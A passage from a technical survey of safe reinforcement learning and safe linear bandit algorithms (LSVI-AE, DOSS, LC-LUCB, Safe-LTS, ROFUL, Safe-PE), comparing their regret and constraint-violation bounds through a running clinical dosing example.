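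The argument from the first action does not require a known safe action in every state. After some episodes, the agent can use cost data from familiar states to certify actions in a new state with similar features. But its data may not cover the next state. A known safe action in every state ensures that the certified set is never empty.

With infinitely many states, the gaps can come arbitrarily close to zero even if every one is positive. The exploration bonus in Amani and colleagues' algorithm is inversely proportional to the gap, so it can then grow without limit. Their regret bound depends on the smallest gap in any state, so it becomes infinite.

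The other difficulty is that knowing c₀ in every state can be a much stronger assumption than it seems. Each known cost gives a linear equation for γₕ. If the features of the safe actions in d different states are linearly independent, the agent can solve the d equations for γₕ and has nothing left to learn about costs. The agent has something to learn only if the features of the safe actions do not span the whole space. This is true in the clinic, where a zero dose always has the features (1,0), and in a tabular MDP with more than one action per state, where every state-action pair has its own feature. In other models, it is more natural to assume that the agent knows which actions are safe but not their costs.

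### LSVI-AE

If no safe action is known in advance, the agent is limited to soft enforcement. Wei and colleagues take this approach for linear MDPs with LSVI-AE (AE for "aggressive exploration"). They assume that every state has a safe action but do not give it to the agent.

LSVI-AE is optimistic about costs as well as rewards. A cautious agent adds the uncertainty to its estimate of a cost, but LSVI-AE subtracts it. Let ĝ(s,a) be the resulting estimate of how far the cost of an action exceeds the limit. In each state the agent chooses the action that maximises

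Q(s,a) − Z·[ĝ(s,a)]₊

where Q is the optimistic action-value from LSVI-UCB and Z is a penalty weight. The ramp function means that the agent pays no penalty for an action that may still be safe, and gets no credit for one that is far below the limit. After each episode Z rises by the violation at that step, and the algorithm also keeps it above a minimum that increases by one per episode, so that it is roughly k or more in episode k.

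The rising weight makes the agent avoid actions that the data have shown to be unsafe. A truly safe action gets no penalty, because its optimistic cost estimate is also below the limit. The agent therefore never chooses an action with a penalty larger than H, the highest possible value of Q. So in episode k, the estimated violation of its action is at most about H/k. Over K episodes of H steps, these estimated violations add up to order H² log K. The rest of the total violation comes from errors in the cost estimates, which shrink as data accumulate.

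Wei and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(d³H⁴K), the same as for LSVI-UCB. They state a bound of H√(dK) on the total violation, but their own definitions seem to give a bound larger by a factor of √d. The confidence radius for costs is of order √d and the uncertainties at each step add up to order √(dK), so multiplying the two and summing over H steps gives dH√K. Both bounds on the violation grow as √K, which they show is the best possible in general for an agent that starts without safety information. Their method also works for some nonlinear cost functions, with a bound that depends on how complex these functions can be.

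In the clinic, d = 2 and H = 4. With 10,000 patients, H√(dK) is about 570, ignoring constants and logarithms. This total averages 0.014 per visit over 40,000 visits, but it would also allow more than 1,100 full doses, each exceeding the limit by 0.5. Many of the violations are likely to come early. Before the first patient, the doctor has no evidence against any dose, so LSVI-AE imposes no penalty on the full dose and may well prescribe it.

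Wei and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that bold exploration at the start makes most later episodes safer. In their simulation on Frozen Lake, with 1,000 episodes of 15 steps, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as a version of LSVI that ignored the hazards, with a much lower safety cost. A standard primal-dual method learned little. The simulation favours bold exploration, though, because an agent that hits a hazard starts afresh in the next episode.

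### DOSS

In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) apply the same kind of optimism to the one-step case. Their algorithm is called DOSLB, renamed DOSS in a later version of the paper. Their main example is a trial of drug cocktails in which each of several side effects has its own limit. The learner may know some constraints in advance, such as toxicity thresholds from animal tests, but must learn the others.

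In each round, DOSS considers every action that is safe under at least one cost parameter consistent with the data, and takes the one with the highest optimistic reward. A cautious algorithm's certified set contains only actions that are safe under every such parameter. The set DOSS uses is therefore larger than the true safe set and shrinks towards it, while the certified set is smaller and grows.

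Chen and colleagues apply the ramp function to each reward shortfall and each violation before summing the two separately. Under mild conditions, DOSS has a total shortfall of order log²T and a total violation of order √T. If we ignore violations smaller than a fixed tolerance ε, the remaining violation is also of order log²T.

The clinic example shows where the √T comes from. After t patients, the doctor knows where the limit is only to within about 1/√t, ignoring constants. A cautious doctor stops short of the limit by about this much, while DOSS goes above it by about as much. The error is 0.1 after 100 patients and 0.01 after 10,000, but over T patients the errors add up to about 2√T. Chen and colleagues prove that for every method there is a problem in which either the reward shortfall or the violation is at least of order √T, even though all the wrong solutions are clearly worse or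 clearly unsafe. A learner can only choose which of the two to accept.

### When soft enforcement is acceptable

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for tolerating small violations. First, harm often increases gradually. A drop in liver function slightly beyond the limit affects a patient almost the same way as a drop exactly at the limit, and engineers usually build in a margin of safety. Second, the limit applies to the mean cost, so a slightly higher dose only slightly increases the number of patients whose side effects exceed the limit.

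Both reasons are convincing for the small violations late in a long run, but much less convincing for the early ones. The clinic could reduce the late violations by giving DOSS a stricter limit, for example 0.45 instead of 0.5. If the error after t patients is 1/√t, it falls below 0.05 after 400 patients, and from then on all doses respect the true limit. The first 400 patients don't have this protection, and the first patient could receive the full dose.

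Chen and colleagues accept occasional large violations as long as the system runs well over the long term. The bounds for LSVI-AE and DOSS limit only the sum of violations, so they do not rule out a severe one in the first round. This risk may be acceptable for a website that sometimes annoys its users, but not if one violation can kill a patient or destroy a machine.

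## Certifying actions as safe, and the geometry this needs

An agent with a known safe action can avoid violations by repeating it. To earn more reward, it has to establish that other actions are safe before it tries them. It does this by applying the confidence ellipsoid to costs instead of rewards.

### The certified set

From the costs observed so far, the agent computes a least-squares estimate γ̂ of the cost vector γ, and an ellipsoid of cost vectors that are consistent with the data. The highest cost that an action with features φ can have under any vector in the ellipsoid is

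⟨φ, γ̂⟩ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

which is the estimated cost plus β times the uncertainty. The agent certifies the action as safe if this worst-case cost is at most τ. The actions that pass form the certified set.

An action's worst-case cost is the maximum over all parameters in the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains the true γ, the action's true cost is therefore no higher than its worst-case cost, which is at most τ for a certified action. The ellipsoid contains γ in every round with probability at least 1−δ, so with at least that probability the agent never takes an unsafe action. This holds even if there are infinitely many actions, because the same event guarantees the safety of every certified action.

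The certified set can shrink when noisy data raise the estimated cost. An agent may still use an action it certified earlier, because the same event guarantees that both the old and new certificates are correct.

The formula may fail to certify even the known safe action. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2 in the clinic. Before the first patient, a zero dose has features (1,0), an estimated cost of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. Its worst-case cost is therefore 2, four times the limit, although the doctor knows a zero dose is harmless. The doctor would have to leave 15 patients untreated before the formula certified a zero dose.

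### Two ways to use the known cost

Amani and colleagues avoid this problem with a projection, as Pacchiano and colleagues do in the one-step case. Let φ₀ be the features of the safe action in the current state. Every feature vector φ is the sum of a multiple tφ₀, where t = ⟨φ, φ₀⟩/‖φ₀‖², and a remainder φ⊥ at right angles to φ₀. The cost splits in the same way:

⟨φ, γ⟩ = t·c₀ + ⟨φ⊥, γ⟩

The agent knows the first term, so it only has to estimate the second. It subtracts the known part from each observed cost and regresses the rest on the remainders. With γ̂⊥ and Λ⊥ for the estimate and the Gram matrix of this regression, it certifies an action if

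t·c₀ + ⟨φ⊥, γ̂⊥⟩ + β√(φ⊥ᵀΛ⊥⁻¹φ⊥) ≤ τ

The safety proof is the same as before, with t·c₀ added to both the true and the worst-case cost. For the safe action, t = 1 and the remainder is zero, so its worst-case cost is c₀. The certified set therefore contains the safe action in every round and is never empty.

The projection depends on φ₀, which may differ between states, so each state needs its own regression on all the past data. This takes a lot of computation in a method like LSVI-UCB, where the agent needs the certified set in every state that followed an earlier action. But the confidence bound does not have to be weakened, because Pacchiano and colleagues prove that projecting a vector and its Gram matrix in this way never increases the weighted norm. One bound on the accumulated noise in the full space therefore covers the projected regressions for all states.

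Roknilamouki and colleagues use a simpler method, based on the difference between an action's features and those of the safe action in the same state. Since the cost of an action is c₀ + ⟨φ−φ₀, γ⟩, the agent can regress costs above c₀ on these differences, with one Gram matrix for all states. In their setting c₀ = 0, and the agent certifies an action if

⟨φ−φ₀, γ̂⟩ + β√((φ−φ₀)ᵀΛ⁻¹(φ−φ₀)) ≤ τ

The difference is zero for the safe action, so this set is never empty either.

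The two methods split an action's cost differently into a known part and a part to estimate. Suppose the known safe action is a standard dose of 0.2 with c₀ = 0.2, and the full dose has a cost of 1. For the full dose, the projection treats 0.06 of the cost as known and leaves 0.94 to estimate, with a remainder of length 0.97. The difference method treats 0.2 as known and leaves only 0.8, but its difference vector has length 1.13, and a longer vector means more uncertainty. With λ = 1, β = 2 and no data, the projection certifies doses up to 0.33 and the difference method certifies doses up to 0.31. If the safe action has the same features in every state, the projection's uncertainty is never larger than the difference method's for the same β. This advantage shrinks as data accumulate, and the difference method needs much less computation when there are many states.

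### A worked example on one ray

Now let the safe action be a zero dose again. The remainder for dose x is (0,x), so the doctor has to estimate only one number, the cost per unit of dose. Its true value is 1, and the true limit is a dose of 0.5.

Before the first patient, Λ⊥ = 1 and the estimated cost per unit is 0. The width, β/√Λ⊥, is 2, so the worst-case cost of dose x is 2x and the doctor certifies doses up to 0.25. The estimate of 0 is far too low, and without the width, the doctor would prescribe a full dose.

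Suppose 240 patients then receive a dose of 0.25, and the noise in their costs averages out:

- Λ⊥ = 1 + 240 × 0.25² = 16.
- The estimated cost per unit is 15/16, or about 0.94. It is slightly below 1 because the penalty in regularised least squares pulls it towards zero.
- The width is 2/√16 = 0.5.
- The worst-case cost per unit is about 1.44, so the largest certified dose is 0.5/1.44, or about 0.35.

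The doctor can learn faster by always giving the largest certified dose, because higher doses are more informative. The dose of 0.35 then becomes available after about 165 patients. If we keep β at 2 and again ignore noise, the certified set grows as follows:

| Largest certified dose | Patients treated so far |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 60 |
| 0.35 | 165 |
| 0.40 | 435 |
| 0.45 | 1,770 |
| 0.49 | 41,000 |

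After n patients, the largest dose the doctor has certified is roughly 2/√n below the true limit of 0.5. Most of the increase comes early, and the certified dose never reaches the limit.

This calculation uses only the ellipsoid, not the assumption that costs never exceed 1. If a full dose costs at most 1, a half dose costs at most 0.5, so the doctor could have started there. This shortcut gives the exact limit only because the full dose costs exactly 1. If the full dose cost 0.6, doses up to 0.83 would be safe, but the doctor would need data to learn this.

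### Why star-convexity lets the set grow

The doctor could start with small doses because every dose between zero and the maximum was available. Amani and colleagues generalize this by assuming that the available features in every state form a star-convex set around φ₀. This means that the set contains the whole line segment from φ₀ to the features of each available action. The segment stays on the hyperplane of a linear MDP because both of its ends lie on it.

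Suppose an action is safe but its worst-case cost M is above τ, so the agent can't take it yet. The agent can instead move a fraction α of the way from the safe action towards it. With the projection, the worst-case cost rises along the segment in a straight line, from c₀ to M:

c₀ + α(M − c₀)

The agent can certify every point up to α = (τ−c₀)/(M−c₀). Let w be β times the uncertainty of the target action. The estimated cost is at most w above the true cost, and the worst case adds another w, so M is at most τ + 2w. Therefore

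α ≥ (τ−c₀)/(τ−c₀+2w)

This fraction is positive whenever the safety gap is positive, so the agent can always take some step towards any safe action. The resulting data reduce w, and a smaller w allows a larger step. After the 240 patients in the example, w is 0.25 for the target dose of 0.5, so the bound guarantees that the doctor can get at least half of the way to that dose. The doctor actually gets 70% of the way, because the estimated cost is close to the true one.

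Smaller steps are also less informative. An action at fraction α adds only α² times as much to the Gram matrix in the relevant direction as the target would, so four patients on a dose of 0.25 provide as much information as one on 0.5.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, base an algorithm on this geometry, with the zero vector as the safe action. They treat the problem as a choice of direction, because if the best safe action earns a positive reward, it must be as far out along its ray as the action set and the limit allow. Going further would earn more. Their algorithm picks a promising target from the actions that may still be safe, as DOSS does, and then scales it down until it lies in the certified set.

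### A counterexample and its repair

Amani and colleagues show why they need star-convexity with an example that has one state and two actions. Action a₁ has features (0,1), and action a₂, the known safe action, has features (1,0). The reward and cost vectors are both (0,1), so a₁ has a reward and a cost of 1, while both are 0 for a₂. According to the paper, both actions are safe, but the agent keeps playing a₂ and never discovers that a₁ is better.

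The example does not work as stated, because the threshold is τ = 2 while the model limits all costs to at most 1. The agent knows before it starts that every action is safe, so it can try a₁. The bounds on vector lengths alone also show this, because they limit the cost to √2. Hutchinson and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis, since a limit that no action can exceed leaves an ordinary linear bandit. The formula for the certified set does not include the cap on costs, so an algorithm that relies on it could still get stuck on a₂ if β is large. An agent could fix this weakness in the formula by using the cap.

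Lowering the threshold to 0.5 and making the cost of a₁ uncertain repairs the example. Let the cost vector be either (0, 0.4) or (0, 1), so that a₁ is safe only in the first case. In clinical terms, the drug comes only as a full-strength tablet, and the doctor does not know whether its expected severity is 0.4 or 1.

The safe action has a reward and a cost of 0 in both cases, so its outcomes have the same distribution and give no information about the tablet. If the severity is 1, the probability that a safe algorithm ever prescribes the tablet during the run must be at most δ. The algorithm's data have the same distribution in both cases until it first prescribes the tablet, so this probability is also at most δ if the severity is 0.4. In that case, with probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm never prescribes the tablet and loses a reward of 1 per patient, so its expected regret is at least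 (1−δ)T.

The doctor can solve this problem if the tablet can be split, because half a tablet has a severity of either 0.2 or 0.5, and both are within the limit. With noise of scale 0.2, averaging over 17 patients distinguishes the two cases with an error probability below 1%. If the severity of a whole tablet is 0.4, the doctor can then prescribe it.

Pacchiano and colleagues make the same point about the multi-armed bandit, in which each action has its own unrelated reward and cost. The agent can learn about an action only by taking it, so no algorithm can solve this problem under a hard limit on each action's cost.

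### Convex, star-convex and finite sets

The earlier paper *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) makes the stronger assumption that the action set is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. Every convex set is star-convex around each of its points, but many star-convex sets are not convex. For example, if the clinic has two drugs and can give any dose of either one but must not combine them, the available features form two segments that meet at the zero dose, and this set is star-convex around the zero dose but not convex. The learner in the 2019 paper never observes costs. It certifies actions from reward data alone, because the cost coefficients are a known linear transformation of the reward coefficients.

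A finite star-convex set consists of finitely many such segments, although it contains infinitely many actions. A star-convex set has finitely many actions only if it has exactly one.

Star-convexity is sufficient for the certified set to grow, but not always necessary. Along a single ray, one certified action other than the safe one is enough to learn the cost of all the others. Suppose the drug from the ray example comes in tablets with strengths of 0.25, 0.4 and 1. The doctor can certify the 0.25 tablet at the start, and after about 880 patients have taken it, the worst-case cost of the 0.4 tablet falls to the limit. If 0.4 were the weakest strength, its worst-case cost at the start would be 0.8, which is above the limit, and the doctor could never certify any tablet.

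Fixed strengths also require slack at the optimum, a gap between the limit and the cost of the best safe action. If the strengths were 0.25 and 0.5, the stronger tablet would be safe, but the doctor would never certify it because its cost would equal the limit. The loss per patient would then stay constant, whereas with continuous doses it shrinks because the doctor can get ever closer to 0.5.

The shape of the set also affects how hard the best certified action is to find. On a finite star-convex set, the certified part of each segment runs from the safe action to a cut-off point. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the optimistic reward along a segment is always highest at one of its ends, so the agent only has to compare the safe action with one cut-off point per segment. Amani and colleagues used sets of 100 segments in their simulations for this reason. In one experiment, Pacchiano and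 colleagues replaced a ball of actions with segments running from its centre in random directions.

A general convex action set is harder to handle because maximising the optimistic reward over its certified part is NP-hard. The certified part is still convex, since the safety condition requires the length of a vector to be at most a linear function of the action (a second-order cone constraint). *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) compares ways around the hardness. Common relaxations solve 2d simpler problems per round, each with a cone constraint for every safety limit, and have a weaker regret bound. The paper's own method adds random noise to the estimated rewards and costs, solves one problem with only linear safety constraints, and scales the solution back towards the safe action until it is certifiably safe. This scaling again relies on the segment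 between the solution and the safe action.

| Available actions | Clinic example | Can the certified set grow? | Finding the best certified action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex set | Any combination of two drugs up to a maximum total | Yes | Hard in general, but efficient approximations exist |
| Finite star-convex set | Any dose of one drug or the other | Yes | Compare one point per segment |
| Finitely many actions | Tablets of fixed strengths | Only if certified actions are informative about the others | Go through the list |
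| Finitely many unrelated actions | One tablet of unknown severity | No | Only the safe action is available |

With several safety limits, the agent certifies an action only if its worst-case cost meets every limit, and the smallest safety gap determines how far the agent can move at first. The limits can also form a corner, where caution loses more reward. If two limits meet at an angle of 60° and the agent stays 0.05 away from each, it stays at least 0.1 away from the corner, which may be where the best action lies. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, introduce a measure of how hard it is to learn within a given constraint set, called sharpness. In their simulations, sharpness affected how well their algorithm performed.

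Some applications have no path of intermediate actions. Roknilamouki and colleagues describe a car that can either wait at an intersection or accelerate hard to merge ahead of another car, but anything in between causes a collision. For such cases they replace star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption, which concerns only the features near the safe action and near the limit.

### Why randomised policies remove the requirement

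If the constraint applies only to the average cost of a randomised policy, the agent can create the missing intermediate points by mixing actions. A policy that takes an action with probability p and the safe action otherwise has average features φ₀ + p(φ−φ₀), where φ and φ₀ are the features of the two actions. As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages cover the whole segment from φ₀ to φ, even if no available action lies on it. The average features of all randomised policies form a convex set.

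Amani and colleagues' RSLUCB-QVI applies the projection formula to a policy's average features and certifies policies instead of actions, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the action set. Kitamura and colleagues also begin with a one-step problem with a constraint of this kind, where the action set only has to be compact. The multi-armed bandit becomes solvable too, and Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for it finds each policy with a linear program.

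In the clinic with a single full-strength tablet, prescribing it with probability p gives the same average features as a dose of p. With the numbers from the ray example, the doctor can start with p = 0.25. About 60 of 240 patients then receive the tablet, Λ⊥ rises to about 61, and the largest certified probability is about 0.40. This is more than the 0.35 reached with doses of 0.25, because a few full doses give more information than many small ones. But as with the coin toss, each of these treatments breaks the per-step limit.

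The same thing can happen in the Frozen Lake simulation, where Amani and colleagues used the randomised algorithm. The agent has only four moves, and the cost of a move is the probability that it ends in a hazard. The threshold is 0.1. The agent moves in the intended direction 90% of the time, so stepping towards an adjacent hazard has a cost of 0.9. If another move has zero cost, a policy can meet the averaged constraint and still step towards the hazard one time in nine.

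## Safe linear bandits: the one-step case

In a safe linear bandit, the agent takes one action per round and observes a noisy reward and usually a noisy cost. No state carries over between rounds. The agent can stay safe by choosing only from the certified set, but the best safe action may lie outside this set for the whole run, in which case ordinary optimism fails.

The regret proof for linear bandits requires the chosen action's optimistic reward estimate to be at least as high as the best action's true reward. This is guaranteed only if the agent could have chosen the best action. Otherwise, the agent may settle permanently on a worse one.

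Suppose a clinic has two drugs that it must not combine, and the expected severity of side effects must not exceed 0.5. The doctor knows that drug A is harmless and has a reward of 0.3 at full dose. Drug B has a reward of 0.8 and an expected severity of 1 at full dose, both proportional to the dose, so the best safe treatment is a half dose of B, with a reward of 0.4. The doctor doesn't know B's reward or severity and has to estimate them. After some patients, each estimate may still be off by 0.5, and by bad luck the doctor estimates a reward of 0.3 and a severity of 1.5.

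The worst-case cost of B is then 2 per unit, so the largest certified dose is 0.25. Even at the most favourable reward estimate, 0.8 per unit, this dose earns only 0.2. The doctor therefore prescribes A, collects no more data on B, and loses 0.1 per patient from then on. Without a safety limit, the doctor would also consider a half dose of B, which has an optimistic reward of 0.4, and would therefore try B again.

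### Safe-LUCB

Safe-LUCB was the first algorithm with a proven regret bound for a safety limit in every round, according to *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019). It comes from *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, where the learner observes only rewards and calculates costs from them with a known matrix.

Safe-LUCB has two phases. In the first, the learner picks actions at random from a small set that is safe for every parameter vector of the assumed length. Random actions spread the data over all directions, so after T′ rounds the uncertainty in every direction is of order 1/√T′. In the second phase, the learner applies ordinary optimism within the certified set. The regret in each round of this phase consists of the usual estimation error and what the paper calls the regret of safety, which is positive only if the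 best safe action is not certified.

If there is slack at the optimum, meaning that the best safe action costs less than the limit, a long enough first phase removes the second part. Once the uncertainty about the best safe action's cost is small compared with the slack, the certified set contains this action and the usual proof applies. The first phase needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/slack², up to logarithms, and the total regret is of order √T. The learner has to know the slack, or a lower bound on it, to decide when to stop exploring. (The paper calls this quantity the safety gap, but it is not the gap τ − c₀ of the known safe action.)

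The paper assumes a convex action set, so the slack can be positive only if the limit does not change the best action. If the slack were positive and a better action existed beyond the limit, the learner could move slightly towards it from the best safe action and get a higher reward while staying safe, which contradicts the starting action being the best safe one. The √T bound therefore covers only problems where the limit restricts the learner while it is learning but not afterwards.

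When the limit does exclude better actions, the slack is zero and the best safe action lies exactly on the boundary, as in the clinic. The proof then has to accept a loss of order 1/√T′ in every round of the second phase. The total regret is roughly

T′ + T/√T′

which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3). The regret is then also of order T^(2/3). For a million patients, ignoring constants, the first phase lasts 10,000 rounds and the total regret is about 20,000, compared with 1,000 for a √T rate. The same bound applies when the learner does not know the slack. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm exists for its setting.

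A variant called GSLUCB estimates a lower bound on the slack during the first phase and ends that phase once it is long enough for the estimate. Its regret bound is proven only for the worst case, but in a simulation with positive slack it did better than Safe-LUCB run without knowledge of the slack. In another simulation, skipping the random phase made the regret grow much faster.

### Why cost feedback helps

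Later algorithms observe a noisy cost after every action and achieve a regret of order √T whether or not there is slack. Cost feedback helps because the uncertainties about an action's cost and reward are then both multiples of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with the same Gram matrix Λ, and both shrink when the agent plays actions in the direction of φ. An exploration bonus for an uncertain reward therefore also leads the agent to actions with uncertain costs.

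Without cost feedback, playing an action may not reveal whether it is safe. In Safe-LUCB's setting, the cost of an action φ is ⟨Cφ, θ⟩, where C is the known matrix and θ the unknown reward vector, so certifying φ as safe requires data in the direction of Cφ. Suppose C swaps the two drugs, so that the side effects of drug A depend on how well drug B works. Treating patients with A then gives the doctor no information about whether A is safe. Random exploration collects data in every direction, which avoids the problem but lowers reward. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore say that their √T method does not immediately carry over to Safe-LUCB's setting, except in special cases such as C = I with convex action sets.

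### The scaling argument

With cost feedback, the agent can avoid the trap in the two-drug example by using a larger exploration bonus. A comparison with a scaled-down version of the best safe action determines the size of the bonus.

We take the known safe action as the origin and describe each action by ψ, the difference between its features and those of the known safe action. An action's cost is c₀ + ⟨ψ, γ⟩ and its reward is r₀ + ⟨ψ, θ⟩, where c₀ and r₀ are the cost and reward of the known safe action. Let r* be the reward of the best safe action, and let w be β times that action's uncertainty, as in the discussion of star-convex sets. We assume that the reward and cost ellipsoids contain the true parameters.

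1. Move only a fraction α = (τ−c₀)/(τ−c₀+2w) of the way from the safe action to the best safe action. The earlier bound on α guarantees that the agent can certify this shrunken action.
2. The shrunken action earns less than the best one. The lost reward is (1−α)(r*−r₀).
3. Multiply the exploration bonus by κ. The bonus of the shrunken action is καw, and its reward estimate is at most αw too low, so its optimistic estimate exceeds its true reward by at least (κ−1)αw.
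4. The optimistic estimate reaches r* if (κ−1)αw ≥ (1−α)(r*−r₀). Since (1−α)/α = 2w/(τ−c₀), the w cancels and the condition becomes

κ ≥ 1 + 2(r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀)

The argument works because the reward lost by shrinking and the bonus that compensates for it are both proportional to w. The w cancels, so one fixed multiplier is enough in every round, regardless of how much the agent has learned.

The agent takes the certified action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is now at least r*. Its regret in that round is at most κ+1 times β times the uncertainty of the action it takes. These uncertainties add up as in an ordinary linear bandit, which gives a total regret of order

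(1 + (r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀))·d√T

For a safety gap of 0.5 and a reward gap r*−r₀ of 0.6, the multiplier κ is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4. For a reward gap of 0.06, it is 1.24. An ordinary optimistic agent has κ = 1, so the factor κ+1 rises from 2 to 4.4 in the first case and to 2.24 in the second. The increase is smaller in the second case because the safe action is almost as good as the best one, so stopping short of the best action loses little reward. Reducing the safety gap to 0.05 while keeping the reward gap at 0.6 raises the multiplier to 25.

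In the two-drug example, the safe action is a zero dose with no reward, so κ = 1 + 2 × 0.4/0.5 = 2.6. The optimistic estimate for a quarter dose of B becomes 0.25 × (0.3 + 2.6 × 0.5) = 0.4. This equals the reward of the best safe treatment and is more than the 0.3 from A, so the doctor goes back to B. The larger bonus does not put patients at risk, because it affects only the choice among certified doses.

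### LC-LUCB and OPLB

LC-LUCB, by Pacchiano and colleagues, applies this argument directly. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates the reward vector from all past rewards, and the cost vector from the part of past costs that the safe action does not determine.
2. It forms the certified set with the ordinary confidence radius for costs.
3. It enlarges the confidence radius for rewards by the factor 1 + 2(1−r₀)/(τ−c₀).
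4. It takes the certified action with the highest reward under any vector in the enlarged ellipsoid.

The factor contains 1−r₀ because the agent does not know r*, only that rewards are at most 1. Suppose the clinic has one drug with a reward of 0.2 + 0.6x at dose x. The best safe dose, 0.5, has a reward of 0.5, so a multiplier of 2.2 would be enough, but LC-LUCB uses 4.2. The algorithm benefits from a small reward gap only if the safe action's reward is close to 1, or if the agent has a better upper bound on r*.

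The regret bound is of order (1 + (1−r₀)/(τ−c₀))·d√T. The proof bounds the distance between two reward vectors in the enlarged ellipsoid by κβ, where the triangle inequality gives (κ+1)β, but correcting this error changes only the constant. The available actions may change from round to round, for example when patients arrive in different conditions, as long as they always form a star-convex set around the same safe action. If the agent does not know c₀ and r₀, it first repeats the safe action to estimate the gaps τ−c₀ and 1−r₀, which adds regret of order log T·max((1−r₀)/(τ−c₀)², 1/(1−r₀)).

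OPLB is the corresponding algorithm for randomised policies, where only a policy's average cost is limited. Like RSLUCB-QVI, it certifies policies instead of actions and needs no assumption about the shape of the action set. It chooses the certified policy with the highest optimistic reward. Its regret bound has the same order as LC-LUCB's but compares the agent with the best randomised policy, which can earn more reward than any single safe action.

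### Safe-LTS

Moradipari and colleagues use random noise instead of a bonus. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, is a version of Thompson sampling, in which the agent perturbs its estimate at random and then acts as if the perturbed estimate were true. In each round it draws a noise vector η and computes

θ̃ = θ̂ + βΛ^(−1/2)η

The matrix Λ^(−1/2) makes the perturbation large in directions with little data. The agent then takes the certified action with the highest reward under θ̃. The algorithm adds no noise to the costs, so the certified set is as reliable as before.

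The noise must make the chosen action look at least as good as the best safe one often enough. Without a safety limit, it is enough for the component of η in any direction to be at least 1 with some fixed probability. Safe-LTS raises this threshold to 1 + 2LS/τ, where L and S bound the lengths of actions and parameter vectors. The safe action is the zero vector, so c₀ and r₀ are zero, and no reward can exceed LS. The threshold is therefore the multiplier from the scaling argument with LS in place of r*.

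The regret is of order d^(3/2)√T for a fixed limit, which is √d times larger than for LC-LUCB. The extra factor appears because the proof has to account for the full length of a random vector, which is about √d when the vector has a component of about 1 in every direction. The standard bound for Thompson sampling without a safety limit has the same extra factor.

In return, each round of Safe-LTS is much easier to compute on a general convex set, because the algorithm maximises a linear function instead of a reward estimate with a bonus. Pacchiano and colleagues warn that even maximising a linear function can be intractable, but it is a standard convex optimisation problem when the action set has a simple description.

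### ROFUL

A fixed multiplier has to cover the worst case from the first round to the last. ROFUL, the algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues that chooses a direction first, avoids it by being optimistic about costs when it picks a target:

1. It considers every action whose estimated cost minus the uncertainty is at most τ.
2. Among these, it picks the target with the highest optimistic reward, using the ordinary bonus.
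3. It scales the target back towards the zero vector, the safe action, until the worst-case cost is at most τ or the action is so short that the assumed bound on the cost vector already makes it safe.
4. It plays the scaled action and observes its reward and cost.

The best safe action is always among the candidates in the first step, so the target's optimistic reward is at least r* without any extra bonus. Scaling the target back reduces the reward, but the loss is again proportional to the target's uncertainty and shrinks as data accumulate. In the two-drug example, the lowest plausible cost of B is 1 per unit, so doses up to 0.5 are candidates. A half dose of B has an optimistic reward of 0.4, above the 0.3 for A, so the doctor chooses B and scales the dose back to 0.25.

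ROFUL and a fixed multiplier both have regret of order d√T/τ, and which has the smaller constant depends on the problem. Up to a common factor, Hutchinson and colleagues' bounds are 2(‖θ‖ + S)/τ for ROFUL and 2(S + τ)/τ for a fixed multiplier, where S bounds the length of both parameter vectors. If S = 1, ‖θ‖ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the factors are 5.2 for ROFUL and 6 for the fixed multiplier. If τ falls to 0.1, they are 26 and 22. A fixed multiplier must be set for the largest possible rewards, which is wasteful when actual rewards are small, but ROFUL's bound grows faster as the limit tightens.

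The paper's simulation results are mostly consistent with this. In 30 trials with ten random directions and limits between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, and ROFUL's results varied more between trials.

### Well-separated rewards and Safe-PE

Once the doctor knows which drug is better, they only have to find the dose. Hutchinson and colleagues use this idea for problems where the best safe action has a higher reward than every safe action in any other direction, by a margin of at least Δ. In the two-drug example, Δ = 0.1, because the best safe dose of B gives a reward of 0.4 and the best dose of A gives 0.3. There is no such margin if the doctor may mix the drugs in any proportion, because adding a trace of the other drug changes the direction but barely affects the reward.

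They prove that ROFUL picks a wrong direction at most

32S²β²d·log(1 + T/(λd))/(τ²Δ²)

times. A direction that the agent has chosen more often than this must therefore be the right one. A variant called PD-ROFUL waits for this to happen and then commits to that direction, which leaves a one-dimensional problem. For a fixed limit its regret is of order d²/Δ + √T, so the main term no longer depends on d. The agent still has to find the limit along the chosen direction, which accounts for the √T. It also has to know Δ in advance. The same approach gives similar guarantees for algorithms with a fixed multiplier.

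The bound on the number of wrong choices can be larger than the number of patients, which makes it uninformative. In the two-drug example with S = 1, β = 2, λ = 1 and 10,000 patients, the bound is about 870,000. It becomes informative only for runs of more than a million patients.

Safe-PE, from the same paper, is for finite star-convex sets and needs no margin between directions. It works in phases that double in length. In each phase, the agent repeatedly plays the certified action with the greatest uncertainty. At the end of the phase, it discards directions whose estimated reward is too low and extends the remaining ones as far as it can certify. Safe-PE uses a looser criterion for discarding directions than an ordinary elimination method, which could discard a good direction too early because the agent has so far been able to play only small steps along it.

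Its regret is of order √(dT)/τ² up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of directions is much smaller than 2^d. This is better than ROFUL's regret by a factor of √d but worse by a factor of 1/τ. The dependence on d improves because one confidence interval per direction is enough. For example, halving the dose of a drug halves both its effect and the error in estimating that effect, so the interval for one dose gives the interval for every other dose. The proof requires the noise to be independent from round to round, which the ellipsoid bound does not.

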